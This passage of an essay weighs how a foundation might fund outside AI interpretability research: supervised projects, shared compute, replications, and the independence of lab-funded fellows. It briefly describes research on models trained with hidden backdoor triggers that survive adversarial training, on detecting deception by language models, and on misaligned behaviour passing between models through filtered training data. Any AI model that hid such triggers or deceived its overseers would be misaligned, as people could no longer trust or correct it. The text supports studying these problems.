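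well-supervised projects = the smaller of (juniors) and (4 × supervisors)

If each supervisor can supervise four projects well, a field with 20 juniors and three supervisors has 12 well-supervised projects. Adding 12 more juniors would not change that number, while adding one more supervisor would raise it to 16.

The price for a senior researcher's group is based on an actual grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, the foundation recommended $737,000 over two years for a group of that name, led by Atticus Geiger, to do interpretability research, write free course materials and run a mentorship programme. Two such grants would total just under $1.5 million.

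A funder can't produce a senior researcher just by paying for one, though. If it hires her away from a university, her students lose their supervisor. A grant does more for someone who is ready to lead a group but lacks the money, such as a new professor. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered start-up money for new academic labs, and a professor who starts a lab with it may supervise students for decades after the grant ends.

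Funders also have limited time to judge applicants. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to distribute to academics and independent researchers. But it says on its *Grantmaking* page that it can consider only people nominated by trusted experts, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. A foundation that picks two group leaders has far fewer people to assess than one that picks 12 or 34 beginners, and the leaders can then choose the beginners.

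With shared computing, the foundation would spend $1 million on GPUs and the rest on engineers to run them. The open-weight model Kimi K3 takes 24 GPUs to run, so 250,000 GPU-hours would keep it running continuously for about 14 months. This would help researchers who have a good question about very large models and can't afford to run them, but it would do little for someone who trains probes on a model that fits on one GPU.

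A new service would also repeat work that NSF has already paid for. Spread evenly over four years, NSF's $9 million comes to $1.5 million every eight months, so the foundation could probably do more by adding GPUs to the existing service. It could also provide credits with commercial providers. The Alignment Project's original offer included up to £5 million of them, according to DIGIT.

The price of a replication is the least certain. If each author spent four months on the work, as guessed earlier, the outside studies of SAEs and transcoders took about 1.4 person-years each. At $200,000 a year, roughly Anthropic's stipend, plus $20,000 for computing, one replication costs about $300,000. Researchers in some places cost less. An Alignment Project grant pays five people at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen to work full time for two years on how models recognise tests. The project's grants did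 not exceed £1 million, so each year of a researcher's time cost at most £100,000, or about $134,000. At that rate, the foundation could pay for seven replications instead of five.

Open Philanthropy suggested one such check in its guide. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained models to have backdoors, hidden triggers that set off bad behaviour. They found that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, failed to remove the backdoors and sometimes made them worse. The foundation wanted to know whether others would get the same result and whether small changes to the experiment would alter it.

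Schmidt Sciences has planned a stricter test for interpretability. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a contest between red teams and blue teams on detecting deception by language models. The blue teams must use interpretability tools to reveal deceptive behaviour they don't know about in advance, so they can't choose an example where their favourite tool happens to work. A foundation that pays for a single replication can get some of the same protection by agreeing on the test beforehand and paying the full amount whatever the result.

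None of the four uses gives anyone access to the internals of a closed model, because only the company that owns the model can grant it. Access is therefore more valuable than money as a contribution from a lab that wants to help outsiders. Only OpenAI can let a grantee test a lie detector on GPT-6 Astra's activations, whereas any rich donor could have given the Alignment Project the $7.5 million it received from OpenAI. A government is better placed than a foundation to ask for access because it has more influence over the labs.

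Splitting the grant would probably achieve more than spending it all on one use. With $1.5 million, the foundation could fund one group like Geiger's, two replications, and about $160,000 of compute, which would buy 40,000 GPU-hours. Newcomers could carry out the replications, supervised by the group's leader. Funding extra places for newcomers makes sense where a good supervisor already has time for them.

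### Would companies pay for the work anyway?

One objection to all these grants is that AI companies and investors want interpretability and would pay for it themselves. As with a newcomer's project, only work that nobody else would have done counts. Suppose companies and investors would have paid for a fraction *d* of the work. If *d* is 0.8, a $1.5 million grant adds only $300,000 of research. The other $1.2 million replaces money they would have spent, and a lab might use the savings to make its models more capable.

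Some grants probably do come close to this. A newcomer who could win a place at Anthropic doesn't need a foundation to pay for the same four months. A researcher who builds general tools for inspecting models is working on something Goodfire's investors have already paid for.

But companies are selective about what they fund. Anthropic's fellows study questions from the company's own list of priorities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, runs an AI Safety Fund for outside research. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content, but none on interpretability.

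Good projects can also go unfunded even when companies contribute. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million at the average grant of £450,000. Its reviewers presumably thought some of them were weak, but a foundation could ask which ones they would have funded with a bigger budget.

*d* is probably lowest for replication, since a lab has little reason to pay an outsider who might refute its claims. The objection is partly right for a senior researcher, because a lab might well hire her if the foundation didn't support her. But she would then work on the lab's problems and supervise its staff, so the grant still changes which research she does and who learns from her.

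Funders could measure *d* by asking rejected applicants, a year after each round, whether their project went ahead and who paid for it. If most of the good projects found money elsewhere, funders should move to work that companies avoid. The survey would cost almost nothing, though the comparison is imperfect because rejected projects are weaker on average than funded ones.

### Can a lab pay for its own critics?

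The other objection is that researchers paid by a lab aren't really outsiders. Anthropic's employees mentor its fellows, and the fellows' projects have to fit the company's research priorities. Anthropic says over 40% of the first group later joined the company full time. A fellow who hopes to be hired has a reason not to spend four months on work that could embarrass the company.

In the fellowship's defence, its results are fairly easy to check. Fellows mainly use open-weight models and public services, so other researchers can repeat their experiments. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and some of it is inconvenient for AI companies. One project found a problem for any company that trains one model on another's output. A model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned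 behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data rigorously.

Lab money is therefore more likely to influence which questions fellows ask than which answers they report. A fellow can publish an awkward finding about models in general yet never propose a study of whether Anthropic's safety reports leave out important experiments. The fellowship is a good way to train researchers, but funders shouldn't count the fellows as independent checkers of Anthropic.

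Researchers funded by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project are more independent of their donor, since they don't have to please anyone at OpenAI to get paid. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says it wants to support research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier labs. The AI Security Institute oversees the choice of projects, and OpenAI has said its money won't influence it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026).

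The fund may still want to please its donors. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project. Fund managers who hope for more money next year may hesitate to pay for a test of whether a donor's favourite method works. Donors could reduce this pressure by committing several years' money in advance. Checks on a donor's own claims would be safer if they were funded by a foundation or government that takes no money from that company.

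A grant doesn't make a researcher independent if she still needs something from the lab whose work she is checking. For example, a researcher who depends on Anthropic for access to Claude's activations could lose that access after a critical paper, even if a foundation pays her salary. Before funding such a study, a funder should get the company's written agreement that she can publish her conclusions without its approval and keep her access until the work is finished.
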